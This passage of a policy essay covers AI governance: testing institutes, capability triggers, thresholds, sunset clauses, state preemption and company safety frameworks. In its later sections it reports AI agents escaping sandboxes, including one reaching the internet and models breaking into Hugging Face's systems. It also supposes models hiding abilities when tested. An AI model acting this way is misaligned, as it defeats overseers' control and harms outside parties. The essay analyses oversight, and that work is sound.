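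Waiting is better if we accept Ord's 20% for the next five years, but the rule is better if we accept the 35–65% that Lifland, Kokotajlo and their co-authors give for arrival before 2028. However, officials with little expertise would probably write a worse rule. If it prevented only 15 units of harm, p would have to exceed two-thirds for the rule to be better than waiting. The dispute is therefore partly about timelines and partly about how good a hurried rule would be.

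Under radical optionality, a government could also pass one or two simple rules that need little expertise to write, such as a duty to report serious incidents within a day, while it builds the capacity for more complicated ones. The strategy is weakest when supporters treat the absence of strict rules as an achievement in itself, because a government with neither rules nor capacity has no options to preserve.

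### Three government bodies

The UK, the United States and the EU each have a body that does some of this work.

AISI has the most money to test models. It is a research organisation inside the science ministry and has no law of its own. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for it in October. The governments of Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer both judged its performance partly by how many researchers it hired from leading AI companies. In February 2025, ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name and dropped bias and free speech from its remit. It has so far survived a change of governing party and two changes of prime minister, a better start than many New Deal bodies had.

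The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. When the government renamed it, it also gave the centre the task of resisting foreign rules that would burden American companies. The centre tests models by agreement with the companies that develop them, sometimes together with its British counterpart. In April 2026 Winter and Bullock put the British institute's funding at roughly ten times the centre's.

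A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte would put the centre into law and authorise funding for it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved the bill in late June. It still needed the approval of the full House, the Senate and the president, and it isn't clear that it has moved since. Even if it becomes law, Congress would have to decide separately whether to provide the money. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that a wider House proposal earlier that month tied writing existing AI programmes into law to a three-year override of state AI laws. The centre's future could therefore depend on a dispute over state laws that has little to do with testing.

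The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal position. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand information from the makers of general-purpose models and test the models itself. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But Winter and Bullock report that the EU is struggling to hire AI specialists, partly because of slow procedures and political pressure to balance nationalities. The office can redefine which models count as a systemic risk, but it cannot change the Act's decision to regulate models rather than companies, which has already caused confusion about when a modified model counts as a new one.

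| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Decision by ministers | Decision by the Commerce Department; bill in Congress | AI Act |
| Money | Extra £120 million in October 2026 | About a tenth of the UK institute's in April 2026 | Too little, in Winter and Bullock's view |
| Staff | Recruits from leading AI companies | Low pay and slow hiring | Slow hiring; pressure to balance nationalities |
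| Access to models | By agreement, including before release | By agreement, including before release | Can demand information and carry out tests |
| Name and mission | Renamed in 2025; narrower focus on security | Renamed in 2025; new focus on standards and industry | Same name since 2024; gained enforcement powers in 2026 |

The UK institute is probably the most useful of the three if advanced AI arrives early, because it can already test the newest models, though a company could stop cooperating at any time. The EU office is better placed for a late arrival, since a future government would have to change European law to take away its powers. The American centre could do more than either of the others if it were well funded and had legal powers, because most leading AI companies are in the United States.

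### Tests that expire

A testing body with plenty of money and good access can still run out of useful tests. AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to beat a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10.

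AISI built harder ranges in response. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with a specialist firm, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had beaten it the first time the institute used it:

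| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range to "hold for a lot longer".

The result doesn't mean that these models could break into any company. The range had no active defenders, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and OpenAI's safeguards were off. Twelve successes out of twelve are also consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%. Even so, Zero Energy can't show whether the next model is more dangerous, because no model can improve on a perfect score.

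The range can still measure speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra was almost three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and cost about 60% less. Adding active defenders could make the same network harder again, and might take less time than building another one.

The sooner tests stop being useful, the more of them an institute has to build at once. If each test takes five months to build and stays useful for u months, the institute needs an average of 5/u tests under construction to keep one working test available. That is fewer than one if tests last eight months, two or three if they last two months, and five if they last one month. If an institute funds test-building as a one-off project, its tests will soon be outdated and it will be able to report only that every new model passes.

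AISI tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. OpenAI released the model the following week, and AISI didn't publish its results until December. OpenAI had already disclosed the danger at launch by giving the model its "Critical" rating for hacking ability. But AISI would have had no power to delay the release if it had disagreed with the company's precautions.

A law that named Zero Energy as the test for dangerous hacking ability would have been out of date on its first day, which is another reason to keep the details of tests out of the founding law. The testing body then needs enough money in every budget to replace its tests, even in years when nothing has gone wrong.

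### The Manchester Compact

The UK now wants other countries to agree on common rules. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that Prime Minister Andy Burnham hoped to broker an AI agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. Burnham gave more detail on November 30, a day after AISI sent him a letter about the growing risks, and warned that AI could soon improve itself without human direction.

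Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for the proposed Manchester Compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers share what they know about the risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good, especially in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

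AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

The second and third guardrails resemble Winter and Bullock's measures on reporting and evaluation, and governments could start on them with existing methods. A country without its own testers could use AISI's, which would spread capacity much faster than having each government build its own institute. The first guardrail is far more demanding. A government could sign it in 2027, but given what AISI has said about current safety methods, nobody could yet verify that a much more powerful system met it.

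The compact is still a proposal, and the announcement doesn't say whether it would be legally binding or what would happen to a country that broke it. G20 countries normally act by consensus, so one reluctant member could reduce the compact to general principles. Those could still be useful over thirty years if governments later turned them into a treaty with inspections.

Over five years, the order in which the government acts is a bigger concern. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. This order is defensible, since most of the companies are American and could respond to a purely British law by withholding early access. But if G20 leaders agreed in late 2027 and Parliament then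 took a year to pass a bill, AISI would have no legal right to test models until the end of 2028. Parliament could instead give AISI that right in 2027, in a short bill that left the standards for the G20 to negotiate.

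## Rules that start, change or expire on a condition

A legislature can decide in advance what should happen if AI becomes more dangerous, so that it doesn't have to pass a new law in a hurry. A trigger is a condition that brings a rule or action into force once it is met. An updatable definition lets a regulator change which models or companies a law covers. A sunset clause makes a law or public body lapse on a set date unless legislators renew it, while a review clause only requires someone to look at it again.

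### How far a rule can fall behind

If a measure of AI capability doubles every d months and a government takes T months to change a rule, the measure will have grown by a factor of 2^(T/d) by the time the new rule takes effect. For example, if the measure doubles every 6 months and the change takes 18 months, the measure will have grown eightfold.

Six months is close to the older trend in METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert working time, that an AI agent should complete half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that time horizons for software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. The newest figure, from Kinniment and colleagues in November 2026, is about 3.6 months, which raises the lag from eightfold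 to 32-fold:

| Time needed to change the rule | Lag if capability doubles every 6 months | Lag if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 4 times | 10 times |
| 18 months | 8 times | 32 times |
| 36 months | 64 times | 1,024 times |

A task that is 32 times as long isn't 32 times as hard, though. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

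The growth rate is more robust than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% error in either direction would mean that time horizons grow between about 23-fold and 47-fold during the 18-month lag.

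A bigger doubt is whether the time horizon measures ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates from a general index of AI ability that the best models of September 2026 had a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. At the same success rate, OpenAI's data on work inside the company imply a horizon of about 12 minutes, and Google's imply about 9. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts. Some tasks in the company data may have been impossible for anyone, which would lower those figures, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. A rule about automated office work could therefore lag much less than the table suggests. The table is probably a better guide for a rule about hacking, which looks more like METR's self-contained tests.

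### The four parts of a trigger

Winter and Bullock recommend "if-then commitments", rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. These shorten the delay because legislators debate the rule before anyone needs it. A company that loses money when the rule takes effect will challenge any vague wording in court, so the rule must be more precise than a signpost, which only warns planners that an assumption is failing.

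An invented trigger for hacking ability might look like this:

| Part | Example | Risk if the law leaves it vague |
|---|---|---|
| What testers measure | Whether a model can break into the hardest test network in current use, without human help | The company proposes an easier test |
| Who judges | The national testing institute, within 14 days of getting access | The company judges its own model |
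| What follows | Only users whom the institute has approved may use the model | Officials have to invent a response during the emergency |
| How it ends | The restriction lapses after 90 days unless the institute shows that the danger remains | A false alarm restricts the model for years |

The law should also cover a company that withholds its model from testing. If the restriction applies whenever the institute hasn't finished its test, a company has a reason to cooperate quickly. But this would also let a slow or understaffed institute block a release by doing nothing, so the 14-day limit has to apply to the institute too.

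American unemployment insurance has used triggers since the 1970s. A state pays extra weeks of benefits when the share of insured workers claiming benefits averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 20% higher than in the same period of the previous two years. The extra benefits stay on for at least 13 weeks, and once off they normally stay off for at least 13 weeks, so a rate near the threshold doesn't switch them on and off every week.

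In late 2010, unemployment was still high after the 2008 financial crisis, but it was no longer much higher than two years before. States were about to lose the extra benefits because the rule depended on that comparison, so Congress let them compare with unemployment three years earlier instead. An AI trigger based on acceleration could fail in the same way. If a rule applied whenever a company's research ran at three times its average speed over the previous two years, it would switch off once very fast progress had become normal.

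### Choosing something to measure

A trigger is only as reliable as the measurement it depends on. When Cotra wrote in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law had set a trigger at 16 hours, nobody could have said confidently whether the model had crossed it. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

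Errors in the human completion times also affect when a trigger fires. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, so a trigger would fire about four months early or late at the newest growth rate, and about seven months at the older one.

METR's evaluations usually take at least one or two weeks, and it doesn't evaluate every model. In May its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a published time horizon. A rule triggered by METR's published figures would not have taken effect for these models, however capable they were. METR publishes its measurements as research and doesn't promise to cover every model, so a government that wants to rely on them would have to pay for full coverage.

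Training costs and computing power are easier to measure than what a model can do, and companies know them before the model exists. But they are only a rough guide to its abilities, and they become less reliable as training methods improve. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched with 10²⁵ in a little over two years.

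A sensible trigger could use both kinds of measure. A computing threshold would determine which models a company must submit for testing, and the test results would determine what the company may do with them. A dangerous model trained with little computing power could still go untested, so the regulator also needs the power to require tests of models below the threshold.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

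A missed alarm leaves a dangerous model unrestricted, while a false alarm restricts a harmless one. If q is the chance that a particular model is dangerous, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm, restricting the model is worthwhile when

q > F/(F + M)

If missing a real danger does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the regulator should act whenever the chance of danger is above about 5%. Most of its interventions just above that threshold would be false alarms, and ministers would still have to defend it.

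Take 50 new models, of which 2 are dangerous. A sensitive trigger catches 90% of dangerous models but also restricts 10% of harmless ones. A strict trigger catches 60% and restricts 2%. A third design sends every model that sets off the sensitive trigger to a second test, which catches 90% of the dangerous ones that reach it and clears 80% of the harmless ones. The average results are:

| Design | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models restricted |
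|---|---|---|
| Sensitive trigger | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Strict trigger | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Sensitive trigger, then a second test | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The sensitive trigger is better than the strict one if a miss does more than 6.4 times as much harm as a false alarm. Making the rule easy to undo lowers that number. If a quick appeal halves the harm from each false alarm, the sensitive trigger is better when a miss does more than 3.2 times as much harm as a false alarm would without the appeal.

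Compared with the strict trigger, the second test halves the number of misses without adding false alarms, assuming that the two tests fail independently. But a model that recognises the first test and hides its ability may do the same in the second, and then the second test would add delay with little benefit.

False alarms also do political damage. Only about 27% of the sensitive trigger's alarms would be real. A new regulator that restricted several harmless models in its first years would give its opponents evidence of incompetence at the age when American agencies have been most likely to close. It might do better to respond to the first alarm with only a closer look, which delays a company by a couple of weeks, and impose restrictions only after a confirmed result.

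### California's $100 million line

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month, partly because it didn't cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous. It would have covered a new model only if training used more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but the bill fixed the cost threshold, apart from adjustments for inflation.

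In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best public one. It built R1 on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. DeepSeek calculated that figure by multiplying about 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It left out salaries, earlier experiments and the extra training that turned the base model into R1. DeepSeek later put the cost of that extra training at about $300,000.

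Developing R1 cost much more than the computing used to train it, but SB 1047 counted only that computing, at market prices. By that measure, R1 cost roughly a seventeenth of the bill's threshold.

Winter and Bullock conclude that DeepSeek would have made the threshold "more or less obsolete" within months. This is a little too strong, because the threshold would probably still have covered the largest American companies' newest models, the ones legislators had in mind. But it would have missed a cheap model almost as capable, and California would have needed a new law to include it.

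Earlier versions of the bill left the definition more open. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the fixed cost threshold to reassure start-ups that the law would never apply to them. A regulator that can lower a threshold at any time can't give the same assurance.

### Who can move the line

The EU's AI Act gives more of this power to officials. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can change that threshold, add other criteria, or designate a model that falls below the threshold. It can't change the Act's focus on models, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for legislators. If the greatest danger in 2035 came from how a company combined thousands of small models, changing the threshold wouldn't address it.

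California took a more cautious approach in SB 53, the transparency law it passed in 2025. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must assess whether the law's main definitions still fit the technology and recommend changes, which only the legislature can make. New California laws normally take effect the following January, so even a recommendation that legislators accepted at once would usually take a year to take effect. In that year, capability would grow 4-fold at the older rate or 10-fold at the newer one.

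New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended in early 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53, applies from January 2027. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that must report every year and can write regulations. This gives New York a permanent staff who might notice when a definition no longer works, though changing the statute still requires a vote.

| Law | Main line | Who can change it |
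|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | A state agency for computing; legislators for cost |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; further duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Legislators, after yearly recommendations |
| RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Legislators, with yearly reports from a new office |

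If advanced AI arrives early, the Commission's power is the most useful of these, because the Commission can act in months. Over thirty years, the yearly reviews could matter more, because they require someone to check whether computing power is still worth measuring. A law could easily include both the power and the reviews.

### Does delegation weaken democratic control?

Voters can't remove the officials who update a definition the way they can remove legislators. Yet a seemingly technical change to a threshold can decide whether a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars may sell its main product. Legislators may also delegate a question to avoid blame for the answer. Delegation also raises a constitutional problem in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political significance,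 and in 2024 told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

Winter and Bullock accept that the worry is reasonable, but reply that legislators can limit what they delegate and keep the agency answerable to Congress and the White House. They also argue that flexible rules are worth some loss of control when national security depends on them. They could add that a definition nobody can update isn't very democratic either, because a law meant to regulate the most dangerous models stops doing what legislators voted for once its definition no longer covers those models.

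The EU has a stronger answer, because legislators keep a veto. A change the Commission makes under its delegated powers takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Congress can't copy this exactly, because under a 1983 Supreme Court decision it needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto before it can overturn a regulation. Presidents rarely want to overturn their own officials' work.

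Officials can use a flexible definition to shrink a regulator's reach as well as extend it, though both sides tend to imagine only the extension. An administration that disliked AI regulation could raise a threshold until no company met it, without asking Congress to repeal anything. One safeguard is to let the regulator move a threshold by at most a factor of ten in either direction before legislators have to vote. On Ho's estimate, that would keep a computing threshold current for about two years. It would also give small companies a limit they could plan around.

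### A start date that moved

The EU has also had to delay some of its AI rules. Most rules for high-risk AI systems, such as systems that screen job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to December 2, 2027, and moved the rules for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. The Council gave its final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

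Late technical standards were one of the reasons. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the timetable, updated in October 2026, explains that companies that follow official standards can presume they comply with the law. The Commission asked for these standards in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one that August. The first standard appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

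The Commission originally proposed that the rules apply six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with fixed dates as a backstop. The final law dropped this trigger and kept only the fixed dates. Companies therefore know when they must be ready, but if the standards are late again, legislators will have to choose between another delay and rules that companies don't know how to follow. A trigger without a backstop would have been worse, because industry experts help write the standards and could have postponed the law by working slowly.

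Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only given itself more time. That time is useful if officials use it to finish the standards. But companies have now seen that EU deadlines can move, which gives them a reason to put off preparing for the next one.

### Ten years or three

A rule with an expiry date can restrict regulators as well as companies. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most of their laws regulating AI. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove that provision.

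A year later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have barred some state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws about how people use them. The overridden laws would have included California's law on disclosing training data and the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, although a document from Trahan's office said that the bill would "federalize" the safety laws. In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

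| | Ten-year bar | Three-year bar |
|---|---|---|
| In force, if passed when proposed or soon after | Mid-2025 to mid-2035 | January 2027 to January 2030 |
| Doublings of capability at the newest rate | 33 | 10 |
| Ord's chance of transformative AI by the end date | Between 20% and 50% | A little over 10% |
| Federal safety rules in exchange | None | Published safety plans, with fines |

A three-year bar is a much smaller gamble if Ord's numbers are right, but not if those of Lifland, Kokotajlo and their co-authors are. They put the chance of arrival before 2028 at 35–65%, and that covers only the first year of a bar that began in January 2027. If they are right, the quality of the federal rules matters far more than the expiry date.

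Supporters of preemption (federal law overriding state law) want to spare companies fifty different sets of rules. Winter and Bullock say most states lack the staff and security to handle sensitive reports from AI companies, though they consider coordinated state transparency laws a decent substitute for a federal one. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum and stop states from responding to new harms. His objection is stronger when the technology is changing quickly. Several states trying different rules are less likely to all get them wrong than Congress is to get a single set wrong.

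In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. Somebody would then have to decide which laws are stricter, and the answer isn't obvious for a state law that demands more audits but fewer incident reports.

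As of late November 2026, Congress had not passed any of this, but other parts of the federal government had acted. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), an executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this.

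Such measures can still change state law. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's act, and the state replaced it with a weaker one in May before any court had ruled. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes the House more likely to back a federal minimum standard than a limit on how strict state laws can be, but a statute would also need the support of the Senate and the president.

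### Do sunset clauses lead to real reviews?

An expiry date determines what happens if legislators do nothing, and Congress often does nothing. When a three-year bar on state laws expires, the states get their powers back, so a sunset clause keeps a mistaken bar from lasting just because Congress fails to repeal it. But a sunset clause in a safety law can let the law lapse, ending companies' duties under it, even if most legislators still support it.

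Supporters of sunset clauses hope that the deadline will force a serious review. Richard Kearney's 1990 survey in *Public Administration Review* found that 36 American states adopted general sunset laws for their agencies between 1976 and 1981, and that about a third of them had since repealed or suspended those laws. Reviews took a lot of legislators' time, and the agencies they closed were mostly minor. Texas kept its system and gave it a permanent commission with its own staff. By the commission's count, the state has abolished or merged more than 90 agencies since 1977. This suggests that sunset dates work when full-time staff prepare for them.

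Legislators often renew temporary laws with little scrutiny. Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Britain's Parliament had to renew the government's power to impose control orders on terrorism suspects every year, and did so until ministers replaced the system in 2011. The legal scholar John Ip found that sunset clauses in counterterrorism law often brought less scrutiny than their supporters had promised.

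Expiry dates do sometimes end emergency powers. Canada's House of Commons refused in 2007 to renew two such powers from its 2001 anti-terrorism law, although Parliament brought them back in 2013. In the United States, Congress repeatedly renewed the part of the Patriot Act that the government was secretly using to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Most legislators did not know about this use when they voted for those renewals. Congress ended the bulk collection when the power came up for renewal in 2015. The deadline gave opponents a chance to act, but they had the votes because Edward Snowden had leaked the details in 2013.

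An AI law would face the same problem, because companies hold most of the relevant evidence. A useful sunset clause would therefore give the testing body a right to the companies' data and require it to publish its own assessment several months before the vote.

The time between renewals also affects how likely a law is to last. A law that expires every five years needs five renewals to last thirty years, and one that expires every three years needs nine. If each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, the first law has a 59% chance of lasting thirty years and the second has a 39% chance.

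The European Commission's power to update the AI Act lasts five years from August 2024, then renews automatically rather than expiring, unless Parliament or the Council objects. This makes accidental expiry almost impossible, but it also makes an unexamined renewal in 2029 very likely. Automatic renewal suits routine updates and basic duties such as incident reporting, which would do more harm by disappearing than by staying a few years too long. A power to halt a company's work on a model should instead lapse unless legislators vote to keep it, because a government that abuses such a power will rarely give it up voluntarily.

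## Safety governance inside AI companies

Triggers and sunset clauses only help with models a government knows about. While a company is still training a model, usually only its own staff know what the model can do, and only they can switch it off.

On September 20, 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was training on search tasks found a way onto the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article on the company's safety measures, reports that OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the work after about two and a half hours. No government could have acted that fast, so if transformative AI arrives by 2028, a few people inside companies will probably make most of the urgent decisions.

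Over thirty years, company governance looks much weaker. Executives retire, investors sell their shares, and a company that is cautious while it leads may abandon caution after falling behind. It can also rewrite its promises. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023. The company had revised the policy eight times by the time *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) took effect in July 2026. At that pace, it would make about 14 revisions in five years and 86 in thirty. If each revision had a 2% chance of removing a particular promise, the promise would have a 75% chance of lasting five years but only an 18% chance of lasting thirty.

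### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for handling the dangers of its most capable models. It sets capability thresholds, which are abilities that would make a model much more dangerous, and lists the safeguards a model needs once it reaches one. It also specifies who decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

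Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, explains that with the right tools the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released Astra, with stronger safeguards. A threshold in a framework like this one therefore works more as a set of conditions for release than as a ban. OpenAI also tests its own model and decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

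### Tighter, looser or gone

The main changes in 2025 and 2026 went in both directions:

| Date | Company | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Tighter: added security levels and a plan for models that deceive their operators | Better understanding of the risks |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Tighter: added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes | To clarify which abilities need stronger safeguards |
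| April 2025 | OpenAI | Looser: dropped persuasion as a category, and allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival released a risky model without them | Its usage rules could cover persuasion; a rival's release could change the overall risk |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Looser: its security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | None in the log, which calls the change minor |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Tighter: added a threshold for harmful manipulation, and safety reviews before some large internal uses | Further research on these dangers |
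| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its implied promise to pause, but added regular risk reports | Rivals had not made matching promises |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Tighter: gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside reviews | None in the log |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Tighter: staff must pause a run if they can't quickly rule out a real problem | An agent break-in at another company |

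Google DeepMind mostly added protections, but it warned in its *Frontier Safety Framework* that it might not adopt them if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. By the spring of 2025, all three companies had made some of their safeguards depend on what their rivals did.

Small changes to a company's safety policy can matter if they come at the right moment. Anthropic stopped requiring its security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders eight days before it first applied that standard to a model, Claude Opus 4.

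The February 2026 rewrite was the biggest change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, that the new version removed this language. It also changed protection against theft by foreign governments from a promise to a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

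Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast", but earlier versions had a clause that let it lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones.

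The argument about rivals is reasonable for one company, but dangerous if every company accepts it. Suppose five companies each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The combined risk is about 9.6%, and it falls only to 7.8% if one of them stops. Each company can truthfully say that its own pause would make little difference, but if they all decide not to pause for that reason, the risk stays at 9.6%.

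Anthropic also argued that the old policy discouraged honesty, because admitting that a model had reached a threshold would bring burdensome duties or even a pause. On February 10, 2026, the company wrote that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had reached one such threshold, the ability to fully do the job of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks later it replaced that threshold with a higher one, the ability to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. It also dropped its promise to write a formal case that it had dealt with the risks when a model reached the lower threshold. These changes could reflect an honest judgment that the threshold no longer made sense or an attempt to avoid an inconvenient result.

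In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which made the higher threshold relevant too. Anthropic activated part of its policy that month, according to a Financial Times report summarised in the Swedish article *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026).

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would keep its promise to pause, and they value the new reports, which explain the company's decisions and cover some models it uses only internally. However, Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) even includes a review by Claude, one of the company's own models, of the risk assessment.

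On November 30, nine months after Anthropic dropped the promise, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a halt to the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had stated in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It is also free to resume, and a halt to general release doesn't by itself stop a company from using new models for its own research.

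### What OpenAI did when its controls failed

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

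OpenAI also introduced a time limit for deciding whether to pause a run. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), its monitoring tools are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run immediately.

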